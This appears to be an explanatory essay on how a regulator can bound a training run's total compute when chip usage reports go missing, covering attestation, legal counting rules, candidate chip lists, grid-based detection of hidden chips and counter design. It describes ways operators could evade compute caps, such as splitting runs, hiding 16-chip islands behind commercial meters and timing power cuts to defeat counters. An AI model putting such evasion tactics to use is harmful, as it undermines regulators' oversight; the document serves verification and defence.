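# Bounding a Training Run's Total Compute When the Set of Reporting Chips Changes

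## Why the total is hard to know when reporting chips come and go

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computer chips carry out to produce an AI model. Lawmakers use it as a rough measure of a model's capability, and so of its risk. They favor it partly because large training runs need physical installations that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect them, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A rule based on training compute sets a threshold, and a developer whose run exceeds it must publish safety documents, report incidents or, under the strictest proposals, stop. To apply the rule, someone has to establish how many operations the run used, and an outsider has to be able to trust the answer.

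Suppose a company trains a model on 50,000 chips for 60 days, under a law that caps any one run at 10²⁶ operations. Every hour, each chip sends the regulator a signed reading of the work it has done. In the second week, one chip's memory fails. Technicians replace it, and the failed chip's last reading never arrives. A week later, a network fault blocks readings from a thousand chips for an afternoon, during which they may have sat idle or kept computing. Near the end, the company adds machines to make up lost time. By day 60, the regulator has about 70 million readings from more than 50,000 different chips, but some are missing, and it must determine whether the run stayed under the cap.

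Such gaps in reporting are normal. Chips and network equipment in large clusters fail often enough that any scheme for checking a cluster has to handle periodic replacements, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

The *operator* runs the chips, and the *verifier* is an outside party that checks the operator's claims. A *chip* here means an accelerator, a processor built for AI work, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's TPU. A *report* is one signed message containing a usage reading and a time. A *gap* is chip-time for which neither a single report nor the difference between two reports shows what the chip did.

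### Operations, peak rate and utilisation

An operation is one addition or multiplication, called a floating-point operation (FLOP) when the numbers are in the computer's version of scientific notation. A chip's *peak rate*, P, is the most operations it can do per second in the number format that the run uses. Nvidia's H100, the standard example in much of the governance literature, can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. The *format ratio*, γ, is the peak rate in the chip's fastest format divided by P, or about 2 for a 16-bit run on an H100.

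Chips in a training run never keep up their peak rate for long, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. *Utilisation*, u, is the number of operations a chip actually does per second, divided by P. The total for a run is then a plain product:

total operations = number of chips × P × u × time in seconds

Sixty days are 5.184 million seconds. At a utilisation of 40%, the invented run comes to

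50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 5.184 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶,

which is 4% over the cap.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a proposal to make cloud companies keep records for AI regulators, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) similarly estimate that around 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation would perform 10²⁶ operations. The footnote with the estimate doesn't give the chips' peak rate. A peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip would bring the total to 1.6 × 10²⁶, while a total of 10²⁶ implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴. The estimate is fine as an illustration of scale, but a factor of 1.6 in an unstated input is far too large for a verifier who must determine whether a run exceeded a threshold.

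Some of the four inputs are easier for an outsider to learn than others. Cloud companies already record which hardware a customer rents and for how many hours, because they bill for it, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find those records very hard or impossible to alter. The chip's data sheet gives the peak rate. Utilisation is harder to learn. Heim and colleagues distinguish a *theoretical* estimate, which uses an assumed utilisation, from an *empirical* one, which uses measurements from the hardware. A cautious verifier with no measurements could assume 100%. For the invented run, that gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations, two and a half times the real figure, and the estimate doubles again if the chips could have switched to 8-bit numbers. A ceiling that loose would put many lawful runs under suspicion, which is a good reason to want the chips' own record of what they did.

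### What the model requires and what the hardware executes

A training run's operations can be counted in two ways. One is to count model operations, which are those the model's mathematics requires. Engineers estimate these with a rule of thumb for a dense transformer, the standard language model design in which every parameter (adjustable number) helps to process every token (fragment of text). For each token, running the model forward takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four. Model operations are therefore roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text requires about 9 × 10²⁵.

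The other answer is the number that the hardware executes, and it is larger. The forward pass produces intermediate results that the backward pass needs later. Storing all of them can take more memory than the chips have, so operators often throw many of them away and calculate them again when the time comes. If the chips recompute everything, they do the forward pass twice, and the cost rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight. The trillion-parameter model now takes 1.2 × 10²⁶. Under a cap of 10²⁶, the same training run is 10% below by one count and 20% above by the other. (That is arithmetic from the rule of thumb, for the extreme case; partial recomputation adds less.)

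Failures widen the difference because the formula for model operations doesn't count repeated work. After a crash, the run resumes from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the chips redo the work they did after that save.

Utilisation can also be reported as either hardware or model utilisation, and confusing the two produces a wrong total. With full recomputation, a run at 40% hardware utilisation has only 30% model utilisation. A chip's counter records every operation the chip executes, useful or not, so a total built from chips' reports counts hardware operations, and u must be the hardware figure. This does not settle which operations the law counts.

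### What a chip can attest

In the invented case, the verifier receives signed readings, which rely on attestation. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes security standards, explains the technique in *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026). The manufacturer builds a unique pair of cryptographic keys into the device and issues a certificate that authenticates them. The device keeps one key secret and uses it to sign claims about its own state. It sends the certificate and the signed claims to the verifier, who checks them against a policy and then grants or withholds some privilege. The group insists on this last step because attestations that are logged but never read have no effect on security.

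Current chips can attest quite well to what they are. The Trusted Computing Group suggests showing cloud customers claims about the vendor, the hardware serial number and the software version. Ansari describes a chain of trust on the H100 that starts from keys Nvidia fuses into the chip at manufacture. The chip verifies its signed firmware at startup and can then produce an attestation report for a remote party to check.

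*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro. The men allegedly got around on-site inspections by setting out dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers after the real machines had gone to China. A secret key inside the silicon is harder to move to another machine than a sticker is.

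The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions and memory accesses, but they aren't a secure measure of how much work the chip has done. They are accessible through firmware interfaces, and Nvidia's engineers designed them for debugging, not to withstand an owner who wants a lower number. In April 2026, Ansari classed tamper-resistant metering of operations as "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop it, and 4 more years before enough of the world's chips have it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that such a meter would need to keep a count of clock cycles or a similar indicator inside a protected part of the chip, and sign it with a key whose public half the verifier received before the counting began.

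Little had changed by September 2026. Avellar and Grunewald list verification methods that the US government or industry could put in place within about a year. To check a chip's location, they use the attestation that chips already have. To check what customers do with chips, they rely instead on auditing the capacity that cloud companies provide and comparing a customer's declared purpose with its line of business. So the hourly signed readings in the invented case would require either future hardware or counters that the verifier has some other reason to trust.

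Even perfect meters would leave gaps in the total. A signature authenticates only the messages that arrive, so it can't account for a missing message or a chip the verifier has never heard of. O'Gara and colleagues note that the operator of a cluster can report selectively unless the verifier knows which devices took part. A failed attestation isn't good evidence of cheating either. The Trusted Computing Group worries that sound hardware worth millions could be condemned because of one bad signal, and its goal, not yet reached, is for nearly all attestation failures to reflect real problems.

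### The laws that count operations

Each law described here uses a compute threshold to determine who owes certain duties, but none forbids a training run because of its size. A developer near the threshold therefore has a reason to prefer a low compute figure.

The European Union's AI Act has the lowest threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. According to Ansari's summary, the developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

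California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. New York and Illinois have since adopted the same threshold (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Of the three states, only Illinois requires large developers to undergo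 a yearly independent audit.

The United States has no federal threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. A federal cutoff of 10²⁵ was still a proposal at the start of December 2026, when EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to it. Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷.

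All of these thresholds depend on compute figures that developers calculate themselves. Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had an independent technical means of checking a reported figure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes California's approach, by contrast, as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while government bodies check the claims. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

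If Sacks's figure is right, reports covering little more than a tenth of a leading model's training operations would be enough to show that it is over California's line. Runs near a threshold are harder to judge, and there may soon be more of them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, compared with a handful in mid-2026. The largest developers would face the same difficulty if a legislature set a cap near the scale of their runs.

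### Why adding up the reports is not enough

The earlier run on 50,000 chips actually used 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations. If 5% of its chip-time fell in reporting gaps, and the chips kept working through them at the usual 40%, the reports would add up to 0.98 × 10²⁶. The verifier would then wrongly conclude that the run had stayed just under the cap.

A simple sum of the reported operations counts a chip as doing no work whenever it isn't reporting. If each reading is true, no operation is counted twice, and everything in the reports belongs to this run, the sum is a *lower bound* on the real total. The sum can therefore show that an operator exceeded the limit, but not that the operator stayed within it. Using the sum also gives an operator near the limit a reason to disconnect the reporting line and leave the chips running, since that keeps the sum down.

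Heim and colleagues say the reverse, that measurements of use give an upper bound, because some of the measured operations may have belonged to a different job. This is correct if every chip in the cluster is measured the whole time. But missing reports can make the sum too low by leaving out some of the run's own operations. When both problems occur, the plain sum is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

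To show that a run stayed within a limit, the verifier needs a figure that the real total cannot exceed. A cautious choice is the *worst-case total*, U, which counts the recorded operations and assumes that each chip ran at its fastest possible rate, in its fastest number format, throughout every gap. The gaps must include the time of chips that could have worked on the run but never reported, so the verifier also needs a *candidate list* of every such chip.

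That caution burdens honest operators. The table adds a smaller hypothetical run on 41,000 chips, with everything else the same (60 days, 40% utilisation, 5% of chip-time in gaps and a format ratio of 2).

| Operations (× 10²⁶) | 50,000 chips | 41,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of reports (lower bound) | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Really done | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| Worst-case total (upper bound) | 1.24 | 1.02 |

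In both runs, the cap of 1.00 lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the verifier cannot tell whether either operator exceeded it. The second operator was 15% under the cap but cannot prove it, because 5% of the chip-time went unrecorded.

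## Deciding which operations, chips and dates the bound must cover

The worst-case totals above rest on three assumptions: the law counts every operation a chip executes, the verifier knows of every chip that could have helped, and the run lasted exactly 60 days. The operator and the verifier have to settle all three before they add anything up, because a mistake about any one of them can change the total by more than the entire amount added for missing reports.

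### Which operations count

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give detailed rules for counting compute under the AI Act. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A provider (the company that places a model on the market) should generally count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It can estimate this from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, peak rate, utilisation and time, as in the invented run. If the number of chips changes, the provider splits the run into periods with a constant number, applies the formula to each and adds the results. It can also use the rule of thumb of 6 × parameters × tokens. Operations count equally at any numerical precision.

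The Commission accepts an estimate that is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used as many as 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the EU threshold. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10²⁴ rules out a total above the threshold.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a different test. An operation would count if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Developers would not have to track other work in detail if it made up less than 20% of the total. They would report both a hardware estimate and a parameter-based one, and the regulator would take the geometric mean. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed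 by a factor of 1.4 on average.

The geometric mean of the two estimates is a sensible central figure, but it can't serve as an upper bound because it always lies below the larger estimate. The 20% allowance is also too generous. A developer that tracks 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations and leaves 20% of its total untracked has used 1.125 × 10²⁶.

The American definitions are much shorter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) counts the compute for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* has the same wording.

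| Kind of work | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps repeated after a crash | Not mentioned | In the hardware estimate only | Not mentioned |
| Work rolled back and discarded | Not mentioned | In the hardware estimate only | Not mentioned |
| Recomputed intermediate results | Excluded | In the hardware estimate only | Not mentioned |
| Synthetic training data | Counted unless public | Counted if it depends on the model's current state | Not mentioned |
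| Later fine-tuning by the same developer | Counted | Counted | Counted |

The entries for the hardware estimate are an inference from Erben and colleagues' remark that such estimates typically capture all computation, whatever its classification.

When a run repeats steps after a crash, only the second pass shapes the final model. A provider could argue that the lost first pass contributed nothing to the model's capabilities and so falls outside the Commission's general rule. California's phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power" suggests that the lost pass counts, since the developer did use that power. On the hypothetical 50,000-chip run, an hour of lost work is 7.2 × 10²² operations, so a hundred crashes that each lose an hour of work would add 7% of the cap to the total.

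Engineers also discard work on purpose. When training becomes unstable, they may return to an earlier checkpoint, change a setting and resume. The European Commission lets providers leave out compute that helps only through the lessons people learn from it, such as exploratory research, and an abandoned stretch of training could look like that. But in the Commission's example of a provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed them to find the 10. By the same reasoning, if a company trains five branches from one checkpoint and keeps the best, the compute for all five counts.

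An exemption for discarded work would also be easy to abuse. An operator could declare a branch discarded and later train another model to imitate it, a process called distillation. The Commission does not require providers to count the compute that trained the imitated model.

The safe way to get an upper bound is to count every operation the chips execute, including repeated and discarded steps. The verifier should subtract work only if the law clearly excludes it and the operator can show how much there was. The amount subtracted must be a *lower* bound on the excluded work so that the result remains an upper bound on the rest.

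Whether recomputation counts can determine whether an operator can prove compliance. The 50,000-chip run had a worst-case total of 1.24 × 10²⁶, made up of 0.985 × 10²⁶ recorded operations and 0.259 × 10²⁶ added for gaps. If the cap follows the Commission's exclusion and the operator proves that its chips recomputed everything, two of every eight recorded operations drop out, which leaves 0.739 × 10²⁶. The amount added for gaps stays the same, because nobody knows what the chips were doing during them. The new total is 0.998 × 10²⁶, just under the cap, so the operator can now prove compliance without any extra reports from the chips.

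### Work done on other chips

Erben and colleagues call the hardware estimate a natural ceiling on total compute, but it is a ceiling only if it covers all the relevant hardware. The hardware most likely to be left out is that used to generate synthetic data.

Their case study is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It needed about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations to generate each move and only about 10¹¹ to train on it. If separate chips had generated the moves, a perfect meter on the training chips would have missed more than 99% of the operations. AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case, but language-model developers also generate training text with other models, often on other machines.

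The European documents differ on whether to count the operations that generate such text. The Commission counts them unless the data is publicly accessible, and includes those spent on samples that the provider discarded. Under Erben and colleagues' test, generating a dataset that other developers could reuse would not count, because the dataset is not tied to the state of the model in training. An operator that follows the Commission's rule must therefore put its data-generating chips on the candidate list.

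### Which chips could have taken part

A *member* is a chip attested as working on the run during a stated interval. Members are the chips that report, so a bound calculated over them alone is valid only if no other chip contributed to the run.

In the smaller invented run, 41,000 listed chips did 0.85 × 10²⁶ operations. If every report arrived, that total is exact for the listed chips. But if 10,000 unlisted chips worked alongside them at the same rate for the full 60 days, they added 0.21 × 10²⁶ operations, and the real total was 1.06 × 10²⁶. The supposed upper bound would then be too low by about a fifth of the cap, even though every signature was genuine and no listed chip had a gap in its reports.

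The bound should start from the full list of candidate chips and exclude only those with evidence that they did something else. The list should still be no wider than necessary, because an H100 that nobody can account for during the 60 days is counted at its fastest rate throughout. That adds 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 5.184 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²² operations, so a thousand such chips add about 10% of the cap.

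The verifier can start from the number of chips in purchase records. Suppose a manufacturer's records show that it shipped 56,000 chips to the operator of the smaller run. Of these, 41,000 reported as members, 9,000 attested that they were working on other jobs, and the operator can prove that it scrapped 1,000. Counting the remaining 5,000 chips toward the run for 60 days adds 0.52 × 10²⁶ to the bound. Untidy records would leave more chips unexplained and raise the bound substantially.

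Sales records cannot show chips that the operator rented, bought second-hand or obtained through another company. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to look for undeclared runs that would also help find these chips. Cloud companies could be required to identify customers who rent a lot of compute, regulators could keep a database of large clusters and their owners, and the law could protect employees who report violations. Models that perform much better than expected from their declared compute would also deserve investigation. Erben and colleagues are not optimistic about any of these measures without new legal powers or international agreements.

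Inspectors can also check the list by visiting a site and matching the chips they find against it. After the Super Micro case, they should check each chip's key as well as its label. At a declared site this mostly requires access and patience, but it is harder to know which other buildings to visit.

### Searching for hidden chips through the power grid

In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (November 2026) examines whether the measurements utilities already take on the American grid could reveal undeclared chips through their electricity use. Parshall distinguishes *completeness* (whether the verifier knows about all the chips that could train a model) from *correctness* (whether known chips do what their owner declared), and addresses only completeness.

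The smallest target is an "island" of 16 H100s, the largest cluster that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. An evader could spread a run over many islands, each training its own copy of the model and exchanging updates only occasionally. With servers and cooling, one island draws about 26 kilowatts (kW), roughly as much as 20 American households. Parshall considers that load too conspicuous for a residential meter, so an evader would have to use commercial or industrial ones.

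An island with its own meter stands out by its size and its steady power use. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings average more than 25 kW, so most are too small to be confused with an island. An island also runs day and night, while most businesses close in the evening. Parshall measures this by the load factor, which is average load divided by peak load and is about 0.5 for a typical business and close to 1 for an island. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kW, only six had a monthly load factor that was typically above 0.9. Inspectors could visit such buildings.

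BC Hydro, the electric utility in British Columbia, has found loads of this size before. Cannabis growers there were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each drawing an estimated 20 to 40 kW. The utility compared the power entering parts of its network with the power that customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the annual theft by more than 80%.

A careful evader would put the island behind the meter of a larger business, where inspectors can't pick it out directly from the grid data. Parshall assumes the host must use at least five times as much power as the island, and estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide 16 chips. Inspectors would visit possible hosts at random. If an evader uses k of the N possible hosts and inspectors visit n of the N, the chance of missing every island is about (1 − n/N)ᵏ. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations over two years needs about 131 islands,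 so about 5,300 visits in that time would leave a 5% chance of finding none.

| Hidden operations | 16-chip islands needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

These figures are for a 95% chance of finding at least one island within two years, when the evader has as much memory per chip as it needs. In the worst case, small islands can hide inside much larger hosts. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency, OSHA, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

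The table is encouraging about secret runs but much less so about the candidate list, because a small hidden contribution can break the bound on a *declared* run. Unlisted chips would have to add only 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to push the 41,000-chip run over the cap, which is close to the top row, where the search takes the most effort. Doing that work in 60 days instead of two years would take about twelve times as many islands, but inspectors would have a twelfth of the time to find one, so they would still need to make visits at about the same rate. The hidden chips could generate training data and send it over an ordinary connection, without exchanging updates with the main cluster.

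Larger sites are easier to find. A single site with 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and satellites can readily detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts. A verifier can therefore be fairly confident that no second data center is contributing to the run, but much less confident that a dozen server rooms aren't.

The inspection numbers also depend on favorable assumptions. Parshall assumes that the grid data is trustworthy, that the evader doesn't generate power off the grid, and that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips. The estimate of how precisely utilities could measure small changes in load comes partly from meters on the Caltech campus, because Parshall found no public data from utilities' equipment on neighborhood power lines.

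The most important omission from the candidate list is the declared data center itself, which the study leaves to a separate inspection regime. An extra thousand chips would increase the power use of a 50,000-chip site by about 2%, and the operator already has the cooling, network and technicians to run them. Checking for extra chips requires power meters inside the site or a physical count.

### When the run begins and ends

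The 50,000-chip run used 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations in 60 days. On day 35, the operator could have saved the model, closed the run and registered a new one under a different name. The new run would then have loaded the saved model and trained it for the remaining 25 days.

| Registered run | Days | Operations (× 10²⁶) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 35 | 0.60 |
| Second | 25 | 0.43 |
| The model that results | 60 | 1.04 |

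Both entries in the register are accurate, and both are well under the cap. Only the sum is over it.

The law is fairly clear that compute from the original training run and from later modifications should be counted together. The European Commission requires providers to include the compute used to produce any existing weights (learned parameters) that a new model starts from. It also treats everything the provider does to a model after the start of the main pre-training run as development of the same model. The California Legislature counts the original run together with later modifications. It is difficult to show which compute belongs to the same model, because usage reports record the chip and the time but not the model that the chip was training.

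One solution is to record a cryptographic hash of the weights at the start and end of every run. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes completely if anything in the file changes. If the second run's starting hash equals the first run's final hash, the verifier knows that they are one run and adds their totals. This works only if the verifier can be sure that the operator hashed the file the chips actually loaded.

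A mismatch, however, does not prove that the run started fresh, because the operator could train the saved model for one more step, or add a little noise to it, and get an entirely different fingerprint. It is safer to treat every run as a continuation unless the operator shows otherwise. Training normally starts from random numbers that software generates from a seed, so an operator can disclose the seed and the software, and the verifier can regenerate the initial weights and compare fingerprints. The legal definitions do not specify a method.

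Matching fingerprints also help the verifier account for the time between runs. If the second run starts a week after the first ends and the fingerprints match, nobody trained those weights in the meantime. If they don't match, the verifier has to treat the week as a gap. For 50,000 chips at their fastest rate, that adds 0.60 × 10²⁶ operations to the bound, as much as the whole first run. Even with a match, the chips could have spent the week generating training data, so where the law counts that work, the verifier still needs their readings.

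Some models are made from more than one earlier model. Suppose an operator trains a model for 0.4 × 10²⁶ operations, makes two copies, trains each copy on different data for another 0.2 × 10²⁶, and then averages the two sets of weights. Each copy has a history of 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations, but adding the two histories gives 1.2 × 10²⁶ instead of the 0.8 × 10²⁶ the chips performed, because it counts the shared training twice. The records therefore have to show which earlier models each model came from and list each stretch of training only once.

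The end date is less definite than the start. The Commission expects providers to monitor their compute throughout a model's life, including after release, so a bound calculated on day 60 is valid only until the provider trains the model again. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

The rules change if a different company does the later training. As a guide, the Commission regards that company as the provider of the modified model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, and the original model is in the systemic-risk class, the cutoff is a third of the EU threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and an independent company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.15 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold,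 but the second company added only 28% of the original compute and would not ordinarily become the provider. The exception doesn't cover a contractor acting for the original provider, so the verifier needs to know who controlled each stage and on whose behalf.

### What to write down before calculating

The operator and the verifier should agree on a record that contains:

- the law or agreement that applies, the number formats it covers, and whether it counts repeated steps, discarded work, recomputation, synthetic data and fine-tuning;
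- the evidence for each deduction, and the smallest amount of excluded work that the evidence supports;
- every candidate chip, identified by its key, with the dates on which it could have contributed and the reason for removing any chip from the list;
- the searches that tested the list, and the largest contribution from hidden chips that they could have missed;
- the fingerprint of the starting weights, with either proof of a fresh start or the totals of all earlier runs behind them;
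- the time at which the count stops, the fingerprint of the weights at that moment, and the kinds of later work that would reopen it.

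## Recording use so that a missing report loses little

Once the operations, chips and dates are agreed, the verifier can start collecting reports. Some will go missing, and how much information is lost each time depends on what the other reports contain. An *interval report* records how much work a chip has done since its previous report, while a *cumulative counter* records a running total, like an electricity meter.

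Take one H100 that starts at 9:00, runs at about 40% utilisation and reports every hour. The 11:00 report never arrives.

| Time of report | Work in that hour (× 10¹⁸) | Interval report | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 11:00 | 1.5 | missing | missing |
| 12:00 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

With interval reports, the verifier has a record of 2.7 × 10¹⁸ operations but no record of the hour before 11:00. At the chip's fastest rate, that hour could add up to 7.2 × 10¹⁸, so the bound for the morning is 9.9 × 10¹⁸, more than twice the real figure. With a running total, the noon report gives the right figure even if both earlier reports are missing.

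The running total doesn't show how the chip divided its 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations between the two hours before noon. This matters only if something changed at 11:00, such as the chip moving to another job. In that case, the verifier has to count the whole amount toward the run, which is still far less than it would count for an hour of unknown use.

Interval reports can work almost as well if each chip keeps its old reports and resends any that the verifier didn't receive. Unlike a running total, this requires space to store old reports, a reliable way to ask for them, and a way to avoid counting a report twice.

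The counter needs a large enough register. A 64-bit counter that counts single operations returns to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ operations, which an H100 at its fastest rate performs in just over two and a half hours. If several reports in a row go missing, the verifier can't tell how many times the counter has returned to zero. At the same rate, a 96-bit counter would take more than a million years to do so once.

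### What a restart does

A counter in ordinary memory resets to zero when the chip loses power. Suppose a chip reports at 10:00, crashes at 10:40, restarts at 13:00 and reports again at 14:00. It did 0.96 × 10¹⁸ operations between the 10:00 report and the crash, and 1.44 × 10¹⁸ between the restart and the 14:00 report, for a total of 2.4 × 10¹⁸.

The total doesn't always fall after a restart, so the verifier could miss the restart. If the chip had only been running since 9:20, its 10:00 reading would be 0.96 × 10¹⁸ and its 14:00 reading 1.44 × 10¹⁸. Subtracting one from the other would give 0.48 × 10¹⁸ operations, a fifth of the real figure. Each report therefore needs a session identifier that changes at every restart, so that the verifier subtracts readings only within the same session.

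*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", a small secure processor that monitors an AI chip and signs statements about its work. The proposal divides that work into sessions. Before a new workload, the operator turns the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The guarantee processor then creates a new session identifier and resets the operation count to zero.

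The identifier shows that a restart happened but not when. Let *a* be the time of the last report before the restart, *b* the time of the first report after it, and C the reading at *b*. If the report also gives the time since the chip started, τ, then the restart happened at *b* − τ and

gap = (*b* − τ) − *a*.

The gap runs from the last report before the restart to the restart itself, no matter how many reports go missing later in the new session. With interval reports, the verifier would also lose the hours those missing reports covered.

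Without τ, the new reading does not lower the bound. The chip needed at least C/(γP) seconds to perform C operations, so the unknown time is at most (*b* − *a*) − C/(γP). If we assume the chip ran at γP for that time and add C, the total is γP(*b* − *a*), the same as if it had run at γP from one report to the next.

Keeping the total in permanent storage can remove the gap altogether. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but it is too slow to record every operation, and frequent writing wears it out. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the total every hour and adding a capacitor that holds enough charge to save it once more when the power fails.

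| Contents of the report | Unknown time | Bound for 10:00–14:00 (× 10¹⁸) |
|---|---|---|
| Running total and session identifier | up to 3.8 hours | 28.8 |
| The same, with time since start | 3 hours | 23.0 |
| Total saved every hour | up to 1 hour of running | 9.0 |
| Total saved every hour and at power loss | none | 2.4 |

(The third row assumes that the last save before the crash was at 10:15.)

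If the chip saves hourly without the capacitor, an operator could cut the power after 59 minutes each time, so that the chip never saves anything and the permanent total never rises. O'Gara and colleagues warn designers about power cuts timed in this way, and one remedy they suggest is to round the counter up at every start. For the total to remain an upper bound, the chip would have to add an hour of work at its fastest rate, 7.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, each time. That is about 0.35% of what the chip really does in the 60-day run, so a few restarts would add little to an honest operator's total, and restarting every hour would no longer hide any work.

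A permanent count of restarts would also work, because the verifier could itself add the hour for each restart. O'Gara and colleagues describe counters that can't go backwards because they burn a fuse at each step. They consider these counters practical only for rare events, such as activating a license, but restarts may be rare enough.

### What could supply the count

Nearly all of the arithmetic in AI training is matrix multiplication, which Nvidia's chips do in special circuits called tensor cores. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate utilisation from two signals that the company's data-center chips already provide:

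utilisation ≈ (cycles with tensor cores active ÷ all cycles) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed).

Multiplying the result by the peak rate and the time gives the number of operations. An H100 has 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations per cycle on 16-bit numbers. At 1.83 billion cycles per second, the peak rate is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, rounded to 10¹⁵ in this calculation.

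Pedersen and colleagues tested the formula on 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, using H100s and the newer GB200s and number formats from 32 bits down to 4. For each combination of chip and format, the average error was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points of utilisation, usually an overestimate. The main reason is that the chip cuts a matrix into fixed-size tiles, pads incomplete tiles with zeros, and multiplies the zeros too. For large matrices, this padding added between 2% and 5% more operations on average, and up to 12%. A hardware count should include those operations.

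Correcting for padding reduced the average error on the H100 to 0.5 percentage points or less. The GB200 readings were about one point too low, possibly because the test sampled very fast. Low readings can put an upper bound below the true total. At 40% utilisation, one point is 2.5% of the count, so the verifier should add a margin of at least 2.5%.

Clock speed is another source of error, because the chip reports its speed only at the instant of the reading. During one long multiplication, an H100's clock varied between about 1.2 and 1.56 billion cycles per second. With readings every 30 seconds over 50 minutes, the resulting error stayed within 0.22 points, which is negligible.

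The evidence from real training is weaker. Pedersen and colleagues compared the formula with the utilisation that training software reported for 608 jobs on H100s. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, when typical utilisation was 25%. Some of the worst disagreements came from software errors. One job reported 54% when the counters showed 26%, because the software used the wrong formula for the model's design. In a separate run on GB200s, the software reported 26% when the counters showed 34%, because it had left out recomputed results. But after the researchers excluded 82 jobs with known software errors, one in six of the rest still differed by more than ten points. The production jobs therefore mainly show that the software's figures are unreliable, and the controlled tests are better evidence of the counters' accuracy.

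These counters have three drawbacks for a verifier that matter less to someone managing a fleet.

They measure active cycles, whatever the number format. An active cycle does twice as much work in 8-bit as in 16-bit on an H100, and four times as much in 4-bit as in 16-bit on a GB200. A verifier who doesn't know the format has to multiply the recorded work by γ, not just the gaps. For the 50,000-chip run, that would raise the recorded part from 0.985 × 10²⁶ to 1.97 × 10²⁶, making the bound useless. Nvidia's profiling software can count operations separately by format, but it slows the program down and isn't meant for continuous use.

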